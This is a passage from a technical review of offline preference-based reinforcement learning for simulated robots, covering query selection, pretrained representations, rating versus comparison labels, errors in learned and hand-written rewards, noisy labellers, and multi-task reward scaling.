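Active choice did not always help. On the traffic-merging task, random pairs scored 21 points higher than pairs chosen by disagreement, which contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that disagreement did better on all five datasets. Random pairs also did better on halfcheetah-medium-expert, by 111.4 to 91.0, and the two methods scored almost the same on hopper-medium-expert. Active choice often did worse than random pairs when reward uncertainty was estimated by dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. But when Shin and colleagues replaced advantage-weighted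 regression with Conservative Q-Learning, dropout did better than ensembles. The best way to choose questions therefore depends partly on the offline algorithm.

Each score is an average of only three runs. Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means, which give more weight to the middle run. On this measure, the advantage of disagreement over random pairs falls from 15.3 points to 6.7 on maze2d-umaze and from 14.8 to 0.8 on maze2d-medium. Random pairs may therefore work about as well as disagreement in a typical run but fail badly more often. That would still be a good reason to choose pairs actively, since someone with a small label budget usually gets only one attempt.

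In a pilot study, six people taught the policy a goal in the medium maze. Labels chosen by disagreement gave a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. However, each person had first answered 100 random questions, and the algorithm chose its labels from those answers. The study shows that human labels can work in this setting, but not that people can stop after 15 questions.

### Ten questions per task

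Reward models can disagree about behaviour that no good policy would ever show, and settling such disagreements does little to improve the policy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore choose questions by value instead of reward. They train several reward models on different resamples of the labels and use implicit Q-learning to fit a value function $V_i$ to each one. The next question is the pair of recorded trajectories that maximises

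$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\right)-\left(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

Suppose one value function gives trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ values of 8 and 4, while another gives them 3 and 7. The expression equals 8, and a preference label for this pair will be evidence against one of the value functions. If the values are instead 8 and 9 under one function and 3 and 4 under the other, the expression is 0. Each trajectory's value differs between the functions, but $\tau_2$ is better by 1 under both, so a preference label would not help choose between them.

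The version that Yang and colleagues analyse mathematically considers only policies that could still be the best. The practical formula has no such filter and can select two poor trajectories if their estimated values vary enough across the value functions. After the last question, the method also lowers the discount factor $\gamma$ at steps where the value estimates vary most. This reduces the weight of later rewards at those steps and limits the damage from errors in the learned reward.

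The budget was ten questions per task, each comparing two 50-step segments, so each task had at most 1,000 labelled steps. OPRIDE's normalised return averaged 67.3 over ten Meta-World tasks, calculated from the individual scores, although the paper prints 65.3. An earlier query-selection method, Information Directed Reward Learning, averaged 57.0, Preference Transformer 31.5, and the disagreement method of Shin and colleagues 30.5. Disagreement did better than OPRIDE at pulling a lever, and Preference Transformer did better at soccer. On AntMaze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and Information Directed Reward Learning 52.8, but OPRIDE did not have the highest score on three of the six mazes.

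Another experiment kept the lowered discount factor and varied only the rule for choosing questions. Average scores over seven Meta-World tasks were 58.1 for random questions, 56.8 for disagreement and 83.5 for OPRIDE's rule. Almost all of the improvement came from a few tasks. On peg insertion, the scores were 13.8, 9.7 and 79.0, while on reaching a point, all three rules scored between 83 and 88. Disagreement had no advantage over random questions here, unlike on the mazes.

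Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 patterns, so most of the information in the policy must come from the recordings. Tests with zero reward show how much the recordings can contribute. The table includes the four tasks for which Yang and colleagues report all of these scores.

| Task | Zero reward | Disagreement | Information Directed Reward Learning | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
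| push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

On push, ten well-chosen labels barely improved on zero reward. On sweep they added nearly 50 points, and on coffee-push, which is not in the table, OPRIDE scored 59.4 compared with 7.6 for zero reward. With so few labels, a learned reward can also be worse than no reward if the labels are badly chosen. Choosing labels by disagreement scored far below zero reward on three of these four tasks.

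The algorithm needs fewer labels, but it retrains its reward models and value functions after each answer, so the person labeling has to wait for the next question. As with ranked lists, several people cannot easily share the work.

### Learning from recordings before any labels arrive

Another way to save labels is to learn as much as possible about the environment first. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, who are a different group from the one behind OPRIDE, do this with a method called FB-PbRL. It builds on the successor measure, which is the discounted number of future visits to a set $X$ of states and actions when policy $\pi$ starts from $s$ with action $a$:

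$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{(s_t,a_t)\in X\}\right]$$

If an arm reaches the open-drawer position after two steps and stays there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the discounted number of visits is $0.81/0.1$, or 8.1. The Q-value weights these visits by reward, so it is also 8.1 if the reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the reward there rises to 2, the Q-value of the same policy doubles, with no further learning about how the arm moves, because the successor measure already contains that information.

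The measure is too large to store, so a forward network $F$ and a backward network $B$ approximate it as $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$. The vector $z$ identifies a task. Training on unlabelled recordings covers many random values of $z$ and also produces a policy that takes $z$ as an input. With reward labels, the right vector for a new task is an average:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}\left[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\right]$$

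The Q-value is then $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, and the policy is ready to use without more training. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

FB-PbRL finds $z$ from preferences instead. It averages $B$ over the steps of each segment to get $B(\sigma)$ and minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp\left(z^\top B(\sigma^+)\right)}{\exp\left(z^\top B(\sigma^+)\right)+\exp\left(z^\top B(\sigma^-)\right)}\right]$$

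Suppose $B(\sigma^+)$ is (0.8, 0.1) and $B(\sigma^-)$ is (0.2, 0.5). The vector (1, 0) gives the observed preference a probability of 0.65 and (0, 1) gives it 0.40, so the loss is lower for (1, 0). The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward linear in $B$, provided the components of $B$ are uncorrelated and have the same scale, which the pretraining encourages. Since $z$ has only a few hundred components and the loss is convex when $B$ is fixed, finding $z$ is much easier than training a reward network.

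The full method then keeps adjusting $z$ while it fine-tunes $F$, $B$ and the policy for this one task on the unlabelled recordings. The preference loss also changes $B$, which moves preferred segments closer to $z$.

### 10,000 steps with rewards or with preferences

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, divided into four groups of four. Three groups each use a simulated robot (Cheetah, Walker or Quadruped). In the fourth, PointMass, a point must reach a goal in one of four rooms. The recordings for each group contain five million steps from an exploration algorithm that ran without a task objective. The researchers used one pretrained model for all four tasks in each group.

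Several zero-shot methods received true rewards for 10,000 steps. FB-PbRL, which is based on the zero-shot method FB, received no rewards. Instead, a scripted labeller compared 2,000 pairs of segments. The pairs were drawn from 400 segments of 25 steps each, which also total 10,000 steps. The table shows average returns out of a maximum of 1,000. Its last column counts the tasks on which FB-PbRL did better than every reward-based method.

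| Group | FB with rewards | Best reward-based method | FB-PbRL with preferences | Tasks won by preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 385.6 | 626.0 | 645.4 | 2 of 4 |
| Walker | 719.9 | 719.9 | 699.4 | 2 of 4 |
| Quadruped | 561.7 | 618.7 | 826.3 | 4 of 4 |
| PointMass | 398.5 | 671.1 | 501.1 | 0 of 4 |

Preference labels gave higher scores than reward labels on Cheetah running forwards and backwards, Walker standing and running, and every Quadruped task. They gave lower scores on both Cheetah walking tasks, Walker walking and flipping, and every PointMass task. Some margins were tiny, such as 984.8 to 982.8 for Cheetah walking backwards, while others were large, such as 889.4 to 604.0 for Quadruped walking. FB-PbRL averaged 668 over all 16 tasks, and the best reward-based method averaged 629.

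Scripted preferences contain no information beyond the true reward, so these wins must have another cause. The important difference is that FB-PbRL fine-tuned its networks for each task, while the reward-based methods only calculated a task vector. Fine-tuning took about 10 hours, after about 20 hours of pretraining for each group.

Without fine-tuning, FB-PbRL averaged 422 over the 16 tasks, compared with 516 for FB with rewards, even though its 2,000 comparisons used 200-step segments and so covered up to 800,000 steps. It did better than FB with rewards on Cheetah and Quadruped and worse on Walker and PointMass. A fair experiment would be to calculate a task vector from the 10,000 rewards and then fine-tune around it in the same way. Until someone does this, the Quadruped result is evidence for fine-tuning more than for preferences.

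PointMass has both poor coverage and weak labels. The recordings concentrate on the top-left room, where the point starts, and few reach the bottom-right room. Rewards are also rare, and a 25-step segment often shows too little movement to indicate where the goal is. A reward label on a step near the goal directly identifies a location close to it, while a preference only records that one short path was better than another.

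The two label sets cover the same number of steps but would require different amounts of work from people. Each segment appears in ten comparisons on average, so a person who watched both segments every time would see 100,000 steps, ten times as many as the dataset of segments contains. The longer comparisons would require watching 800,000 steps. They raised the fine-tuned method's average from 668 to 701, an improvement of only about 5 per cent for eight times as much viewing.

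Fewer comparisons may also be enough. With the 25-step segments, cutting the pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on Quadruped by only about 10 per cent, and FB-PbRL still outperformed the strongest reward-based method there. On Walker, FB-PbRL fell slightly behind one of the reward-based methods when it had fewer than 500 pairs.

Most of this efficiency seems to come from the pretraining. With 2,000 comparisons of 200-step segments on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, FB-PbRL averaged 744, while the active method of Shin and colleagues averaged 387. A version of FB-PbRL that kept the pretraining but used an ordinary reward model averaged 617, so it kept about two thirds of the advantage over Shin and colleagues' method.

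Yang and colleagues also used human labels from earlier work. With 200 human comparisons on a Meta-World button task, FB-PbRL succeeded in 71.2 per cent of episodes and LiRE, the ranked-list method, in 70.0 per cent. With 100 comparisons for a simulated hand that turns a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 on one dataset and 89.0 on another. But 60 and 55 per cent of the labels on these datasets, respectively, contradict the true reward, which is worse than random labelling. High scores from such labels suggest that the policy learned mostly from the recordings rather than the preferences. A training run with zero reward could check this.

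### Ratings or comparisons?

A person can also watch one segment and rate it as bad, neutral or good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that ratings use human time better than binary comparisons, because a comparison gives only one bit and cannot show that both segments are poor. The advantage is larger when the budget limits the number of segments watched, since each comparison requires watching two.

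| Label | Segments watched | Most bits per label | Most bits per segment watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison without ties | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Comparison with ties | 2 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Rating with three levels | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Rating with five levels | 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

A labeller with time to watch 1,000 segments could therefore give 1,000 ratings or 500 comparisons. Ratings provide the maximum information only if people use all levels equally often. If 80 per cent of segments are bad, and the rest are split evenly between neutral and good, a three-level rating provides 0.92 bits on average. Such uneven ratings are likely when most of the recorded behaviour is poor, but comparisons can still separate bad segments from worse ones.

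Ratings also imply comparisons. If a person rates 100 segments on a four-point scale and gives each rating to 25 of them, those 100 labels imply 3,750 ordered pairs, because every segment ranks above all segments with lower ratings. As with ranked lists, these pairs are not independent, and together they contain at most 200 bits of information.

R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, takes one trajectory from each rating level and ranks them by predicted return. It then minimises the average squared difference between rank and rating. Suppose a person rates segments A, C and B as 2, 1 and 0, but the reward model predicts returns of 0.9, 1.1 and $-0.5$. Their predicted ranks are 1, 2 and 0, so the loss is $(1+1+0)/3$, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks do not change when a return changes slightly, so a loss based on them has no useful gradient for training the network. R4 therefore uses soft ranks,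 which change gradually as the returns change.

An earlier rating method pushes all returns within a level towards one midpoint. R4 uses only the order of the levels, so segments with the same rating can have very different returns. Its loss is lowest for exactly the reward functions that put the levels in the right order, provided that the ratings contain no errors, the possible reward functions include the true one, and the ranking is exact. R4 therefore learns nothing about how far apart the levels are. For segments of equal length, adding a constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, as it does with comparisons.

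Kharyal and colleagues report that, with simulated feedback, R4 matched or outperformed existing rating and preference methods on simulated robots. Some experiments collected feedback while the policy was learning, and others used a fixed set of labelled trajectories. They use "offline" to describe how people give feedback, so the policy may still train in the environment afterwards. The main argument against ratings is that people give them inconsistently, and simulated ratings leave out that inconsistency.

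The evidence from people is mixed. In a study of two robot tasks, participants reported that giving ratings took little mental effort, and R4 did better than the earlier rating method, although people differed considerably in how they rated. The study did not test ratings against comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less demanding than comparisons and had more success with ratings. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring, but the two findings may be compatible, because choosing among a few named levels is easier than giving an exact number.

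A calibration study could settle this by having people rate and compare the same segments, with equal time for each method, and then training offline policies on each set of labels with the same algorithm. The study should also include comparisons in which people say how strongly they prefer a segment. Kharyal and colleagues cite work from 2021 that found such graded answers more useful than plain ones, and with five grades one answer can contain up to 2.32 bits without any extra viewing.

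## What errors arise in learned rewards and in hand-written ones?

More labels correct some errors in a learned reward but not others. A reward model can give wrong values to steps unlike any that people compared, or reward the wrong steps within a segment. People can also give wrong or contradictory labels. A hand-written reward avoids most of these problems, but if the formula leaves out something its designer wants, more recordings will not correct the omission.

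### Steps unlike any labelled step

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) trained reward models on 60 comparisons between 50-step segments. These segments contain at most 6,000 different steps. A D4RL dataset can have a million, so the reward model has to extrapolate to at least 99.4 per cent of them.

Suppose the drawer labels cover only reaching for the handle, pulling it and moving away. If an unlabelled recording shows the arm pushing the drawer shut, the labels don't determine the reward for that step. The network may well give it a reward similar to the one for pulling, because the arm is holding the handle in both cases.

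Pessimism in the offline algorithm does not prevent this error, because the push is in the recordings and is missing only from the labelled segments. The learner would also have to be pessimistic about the reward, as in the theoretical algorithms that consider every reward function consistent with the labels. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most practical methods omit this step because the set of such functions is hard to construct for a neural network.

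A less demanding safeguard is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. If five models give the push rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives −0.16. This fails when all five models make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they learn from the same labels.

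### Credit for the wrong steps

A preference label applies to a whole segment, so the reward model has to infer which steps made the segment better. It can end up rewarding something that only accompanies success, an error researchers call causal confusion. In the drawer recordings, the gripper closes before every successful pull. If every preferred segment shows a closed gripper and every rejected one an open gripper, a reward for closing the gripper fits the labels as well as a reward for moving the drawer. A policy trained on the first reward might close its gripper in mid-air. More labels of the same kind do not help, but a single comparison between a closed gripper in mid-air and an open gripper nudging the drawer would distinguish the two rewards.

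Yuan and colleagues point out that a burst of high joint speed in a walking robot can look good by itself and still lead to a fall. In their experiments with crowdsourced labels, an ordinary reward model, which scores each step separately, averaged 60.7 over six walking datasets, while a transformer that reads the preceding steps averaged 77.4.

That gap may be due in large part to how Tu and colleagues trained the ordinary model. They list an average of 81.2 on the same six datasets for an earlier two-stage method that used labels from the same crowdsourced collection and also ran implicit Q-learning. They also tried both kinds of reward model and found the one that scores steps separately more stable.

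The label for an action can also reflect what the policy did afterwards, so Cho and colleagues link each segment to the policy that produced it. They tested this on six Meta-World tasks, first with existing recordings and then with a mixture of recordings from two weak policies, which had success rates of 20 and 50 per cent. The table shows average success rates when the labels compare all pairs of segments.

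| Method | Existing recordings | Mixture of weak policies |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Two-stage method with implicit Q-learning | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Policy-labeled Preference Learning | 68.2% | 57.5% |

Contrastive Preference Learning, which treats every segment as if the best policy had produced it, lost about 17 points. The other two methods lost between 10 and 11. Knowing which policy produced each segment seems to help direct methods, but the two-stage method lost about as little without that knowledge. Some of the loss must come from the poorer quality of the recordings.

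### How joining recordings amplifies an error

An algorithm such as implicit Q-learning can join recordings in many ways, and it chooses the combination with the highest learned return. If ten routes all have a true return of 4 and the reward model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chosen route will have a learned return of about 4.8 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of routes.

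In an example from Tu and colleagues, an agent starts in state 1 or 2, passes through state 3 or 4 and finishes in state 5 or 6. The step from 4 to 5 has a true reward of 2, but the reward model gives it 3. The table's rewards for the other steps are made up to complete the example.

| Path | In the recordings? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5 | Yes | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
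| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 2, 4, 6 | Yes | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 1, 4, 6 | Yes | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| 1, 4, 5 | No | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |

The learned rewards rank all four recorded paths correctly. Their only error is to assign one unit of reward to the second step of the top path instead of the first. Starting from state 1, however, the algorithm chooses the unrecorded path through state 4, which has a learned return of 4.5, over the better path through state 3. Pessimism about actions does not prevent this either, because both steps of the new path are in the recordings. Comparing single steps could expose the error, because the steps from 4 to 5 and from 3 to 5 have the same true reward, but the learned reward is 1 higher for the step from 4 to 5.

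### Tying the policy to recorded returns

Their remedy, In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR), builds on the decision transformer, a network trained to reproduce the recorded action from recent states and actions and the return still to come in the recording. At test time, the user asks for a high return. In the example, recordings that start in state 1 have learned returns of 4 and 1.5, so asking for a high return leads to state 3. The network never adds rewards from two recordings, so the overrated combination never arises.

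The price is that a decision transformer also misses combinations that really are better. DTR therefore trains Q-values on the learned rewards as well, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}$ measures how far the network's predicted actions $\hat a_i$ and states are from the recorded ones. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to follow good recordings and only later departs from them to gain value. At test time, DTR requests five different returns, from half to twice the highest in the dataset, and takes the resulting action with the highest Q-value.

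DTR also changes how the outputs of several reward models are combined. Tu and colleagues noticed that the raw outputs barely differed between steps. Rescaling their average magnified these differences but also the errors, especially overestimates. Rescaling each model's output before averaging magnified the errors less.

They tested DTR on D4RL with 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons per dataset. The table shows average normalised scores, all with learned rewards.

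| Method | Nine walking datasets | Six robot-hand datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision transformer | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Decision transformer with Q-values | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

The plain decision transformer did worse than implicit Q-learning on the walking data, so following recorded returns is not enough by itself. Holding $\lambda$ constant lowered DTR's walking average to 79.6, and removing the rescaling lowered it to 80.3. DTR took about ten hours to train on each walking task, compared with five for implicit Q-learning.

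It is less clear that DTR wins because it guards against reward errors. Nearly half its lead over implicit Q-learning on the walking data comes from hopper-medium, where DTR scored 90.7 and implicit Q-learning scored 50.8. In the wrong-reward audit, a constant reward had worked as well as the true one on that dataset, so DTR may simply learn better from those recordings. When Tu and colleagues ran versions of DTR on true rewards, the rescaling reduced performance considerably, which suggests that it does compensate for a weakness of learned rewards. To test the rest of the method, one could train DTR and implicit Q-learning on both true and learned rewards and check whether DTR's lead is larger with the learned ones.

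### Wrong labels

Suppose a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, but random noise flips a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers. If $p$ is the original probability of preferring a segment, the probability after flipping is $(1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p)$. With 20 per cent flipped, a true return difference of 0.5 looks like 0.30 and a difference of 5 looks like 1.36. The segments keep their order as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but large differences shrink more than small ones. With unlimited labels, this shrinkage would matter mainly where the policy has to weigh one uncertain outcome against another.

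With a few hundred labels, the reward model can also fit individual labelling mistakes. If it correctly gives a segment a 95 per cent chance of being preferred, a flipped label affects the next training step 19 times as much as a correct one, because the update grows with the gap between the label and the predicted probability.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, avoid fitting pairs at all. Their method, SARA, separates the pairs into a set of preferred segments and a set of rejected ones. Training proceeds in three steps:

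1. One transformer turns each segment into a vector.
2. A second transformer summarises a random half of each set as a single vector.
3. The loss pulls the two preferred summaries together and pushes them away from the rejected ones.

The halves change on every pass through the data, so a few mislabelled segments have little effect on what the summaries share. After training, the reward at each step is the similarity between the recording so far and a summary of all the preferred segments. The method does not keep track of which segment beat which. On the drawer task, segment C beat B and lost to A, so it would belong to both the preferred and the non-preferred set.

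Rajaram and colleagues took existing preference datasets of 100 to 500 pairs, flipped 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels that were not ties, and trained policies with eight random seeds. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, a version of Preference Transformer that ignores the highest-loss labels during training, and Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization. The table shows normalised scores averaged over four walking datasets and two kitchen datasets. Implicit Q-learning with the true reward averaged 76.2.

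| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With filtering | Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA has almost no advantage over Preference Transformer when up to 10 per cent of labels are flipped, but leads by about 10 points at higher flip rates. Filtering slightly reduces performance when the labels are good and improves it when many are wrong. Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over each method is statistically significant across the 24 combinations of dataset and flip rate. That test probably overstates the certainty, because each of the six datasets appears four times.

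The match with the true reward is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the kitchen-partial dataset, the true reward scored only 44.9, while Preference Transformer scored 50.9 even with 40 per cent of its labels flipped. On walker2d-medium-expert, flipping 40 per cent of the labels reduced the correlation between Preference Transformer's learned rewards and the true ones from 0.50 to −0.14, yet its score fell only from 109.7 to 93.7. On kitchen-mixed, the filtered version scored 46.4 with a correlation of −0.49, while the true reward scored 54.0. Pessimism apparently allows policies to score well on some of these datasets despite bad rewards. SARA's rewards had the highest correlation in all 24 combinations, which is better evidence than the scores alone that the method resists flipped labels.

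However, random flips are milder than systematic errors. If most labellers mistake speed for stability, fast movement will be common throughout the preferred set, and SARA's summary will include it.

### Labellers with different standards

Two people can also disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose one judges a walking robot by its speed and the other by its steadiness. If both compare a fast, unsteady clip with a slow, steady one, a single reward model fits their labels best by predicting a tie, even though neither person sees the clips as equal.

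Yuan and colleagues designed PrefMoE for such conflicts. It has four specialised parts, called experts, and a small network sets the weight of each based on the segment. The researchers drew a fixed number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. On the walking datasets, PrefMoE and the same transformer without separate experts scored about the same with 10 annotators. As the number of annotators grew, the score of the version without experts fell while PrefMoE's hardly changed, and at 100 PrefMoE led by about six points.

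PrefMoE was also fairly robust to random label errors. When Yuan and colleagues flipped labels on top of the existing disagreement, each extra 10 per cent of labels flipped lowered PrefMoE's score by about 3.4 points and the single model's by 6.8. A method that filters out suspicious labels dropped only 2.5 points, but it started from a much lower score. On Meta-World, the same method did worse than an ordinary reward model on three of five tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter discarded correct labels on close comparisons.

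The weights in PrefMoE depend on the segment, not on who labelled it. The model can therefore learn that people care about steadiness in some situations and speed in others, but it still gives only one answer when two people disagree about the same pair. Part of the gain may come from having more parameters, since four experts make a larger network than one. Comparing PrefMoE with a single model of equal size would show how much. Yuan and colleagues' lead over their ordinary reward model also looks smaller given that Tu and colleagues list 81.2 for the two-stage method, against PrefMoE's average of 83.5 on those six datasets.

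Zhou and Biyik had trouble with crowdsourced labels too. None of the five methods they tried predicted held-out answers well, and choosing questions actively did not help. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a quarter of people disagree with the majority on every pair, even a perfect model can reach an average log-likelihood of only −0.56, compared with −0.69 for guessing.

### Does better preference prediction give a better policy?

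Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of tracking uncertainty in a reward model. Their own method describes the uncertainty with 200 numbers instead of all the network's weights, and updates them after each answer from the labeller. They scored the methods by log-likelihood on held-out comparisons, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the labeller's actual answers. With scripted labels on 12 D4RL datasets, the scores differed markedly, and their method's was among the best.

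They then relabelled the datasets with each method's rewards and trained policies with implicit Q-learning. The differences largely disappeared. Averaged over the 12 datasets, the methods that actively chose their questions all produced similar policies, which performed as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik note that earlier work on control and language models, including a 2022 paper by Tien and colleagues, also found that better preference prediction does not consistently produce better policies.

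One explanation is that rewards matter little when training on some of the datasets. Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with zero reward, and they caution that an offline algorithm's use of the reward depends heavily on the recorded data.

Log-likelihood also penalises errors that make no difference to the policy. Suppose every comparison has a true return difference of 1, so the better segment wins 73 per cent of the time. A perfect reward model has an average log-likelihood of −0.58. Tripling all its rewards would lower this to −0.86, which is worse than guessing, without changing the best policy. Zhou and Biyik normalised the rewards before training, which removes such differences in scale.

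Accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that a model predicts correctly, does not depend on scale. But the held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so they do not include the new combinations that an offline algorithm builds. In the six-state example, the reward model would have perfect accuracy on the recorded paths and still lead to the wrong policy from state 1.

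Held-out accuracy is useful for deciding when to stop training a reward model, and a model that does no better than guessing has learned nothing. But accuracy is a poor way to choose between two models that both predict fairly well. To compare them, researchers need to train policies with each model, using a dataset that has passed the wrong-reward test. Accuracy would also be more informative if it were measured on short segments from places where recordings cross, because a policy can switch from one recording to another there.

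### Errors in hand-written rewards

A hand-written formula gives the same answer every time and needs no extrapolation from labelled segments. Its errors come from what the designer left out, how they weighted the parts, and what the robot can measure. For example, the Ant robot's formula included a bonus for staying upright, but labels from people who preferred upright clips worked better. Rajaram and colleagues point out that a real-world reward may need motion trackers or a computer vision system, so even a correct formula can receive wrong inputs.

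Partial credit can also give a higher return to a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose the reward at each step is the fraction by which the drawer is open, and the drawer stays in its final position for nearly the whole episode. One policy always opens the drawer 90 per cent of the way. Another opens it completely in 60 per cent of episodes and misses the handle in the rest. The first averages about 0.9 per step and never succeeds, while the second averages about 0.6 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A perfect policy would do best on both measures, so the problem arises only when learning is imperfect, as it usually is offline. Adding a bonus of more than 0.5 for every step with the drawer fully open would give the second policy the higher return.

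A reward can also describe the goal correctly but be hard to learn from. Cho and colleagues plotted 5,000 samples from Meta-World's bin-picking task, where the true reward comes mainly when the task is complete. Such a reward gives little information about early steps, and a scripted labeller that sums it would mark most comparisons between early segments as ties. Meta-World's two reward versions led to very different success rates on the same tasks, which also shows how much the details of a formula matter.

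The table compares the errors of a formula with those of a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Error | Hand-written reward | Reward learned from preferences | Do more preference labels help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values on unfamiliar steps | Only if the formula or its sensors fail there | Common when labels are few | Yes, if they cover new behaviour |
| Credit for the wrong steps | Possible when the designer gives partial credit | Common, because each label covers many steps | Yes, especially on short segments |
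| A feature that merely accompanies success | Possible when the real goal is hard to measure | Possible | Only if the comparisons separate the two |
| Random mistakes | Only from faulty measurements | Common | Yes |
| A goal that is missing or has the wrong weight | Common | Possible if labellers share a bias or cannot see the problem | Not if the new labels share the fault |

When a scripted labeller generates preferences from a hand-written reward formula, a reward model trained on them adds its own errors to the formula's. Benchmarks usually score the trained policy with the same formula, so a low score can reveal errors in the reward model or the policy learner, but not in the formula itself.

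## What changes when one dataset covers many tasks?

Training one policy on many tasks with reward labels requires a reward function for every task, rewards on comparable scales, and a way to make one task's recordings useful for another. Preference labels help with the scales, but there is little evidence that they work better than rewards across tasks. In the main test, on ten Meta-World tasks, a preference-trained policy did about as well as implicit Q-learning with the true rewards. Part of the policy's preference data added no information beyond which task each recording came from.

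### Rewards on different scales

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 on one task and from 0 to 1 on another, and a single network learns to predict both by minimising the total squared error. Suppose also that early in training, its predictions are off by a tenth of each task's range.

| | Rewards from 0 to 10 | Rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Squared error | 1 | 0.01 |
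| Share of the loss | 99% | 1% |

Reducing the first task's error by 1 per cent, from 1 to 0.99, lowers the loss by 0.02. Eliminating the second task's error lowers it by only 0.01. Training therefore puts little weight on the second task until the first task's error is almost gone.

The mismatch also affects the policy, because implicit Q-learning weights each recorded action by $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the action's advantage. For example, a good action might have an advantage equal to a tenth of the task's reward range, and a bad action an advantage equally far below zero. With $\beta = 3$, the good action gets about 400 times the bad one's weight on the first task but only 1.8 times on the second, so on the second task the policy copies both almost equally.

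The usual remedy is to normalise rewards, for example by dividing each task's rewards by the largest possible reward for that task. In the example, each task then accounts for half the loss, and the best policy for each task stays the same. Dividing by the largest recorded reward is riskier. If no drawer recording earns more than 0.4, a half-open drawer could get a reward of 1, the same as a complete success on the button task. Equal ranges also don't guarantee equal influence. A reward that is 1 on one step in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while one spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29.

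*DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences in return scale, along with uneven data, can bias estimates of the return a policy can achieve. The policy may then aim for returns it cannot reach. Among the online methods the paper lists for 50 Meta-World tasks, the best adapts each task's reward scale during training and has a success rate of 83.2 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent for the next best. That method also changes how the network adapts to each task, so reward scaling may explain only part of its lead.

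Preference labels do not depend on the reward scale. Each comparison, whatever its task, adds one cross-entropy term to the loss, and the slope of that term in the predicted return difference is never steeper than 1. However, the scale problem can reappear when a reward model converts the labels into rewards. If people agree on 95 per cent of comparisons on one task and 73 per cent on another, the Bradley-Terry model fits typical return differences of 2.9 and 1.0. A two-stage pipeline for several tasks therefore needs normalisation as well.

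### Using one task's recordings for another

Segment B, the button recording, can be relabelled with drawer rewards because the drawer and the button are on the same bench. Meta-World's tasks share a robot but differ in their objects, so a button recording usually contains no drawer from which to compute the reward. Some pairs of tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer, do use the same object.

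Correctly relabelled recordings can still make a policy worse. Suppose a team adds 900 button recordings to 100 drawer recordings, so that in some starting state 90 per cent of recorded actions head for the button and 10 per cent for the handle. A policy that copies recorded actions by weight will favour the handle only if each handle action has more than nine times the weight of a button action. With $\beta = 3$, the handle action's advantage must exceed the button action's by at least 0.73.

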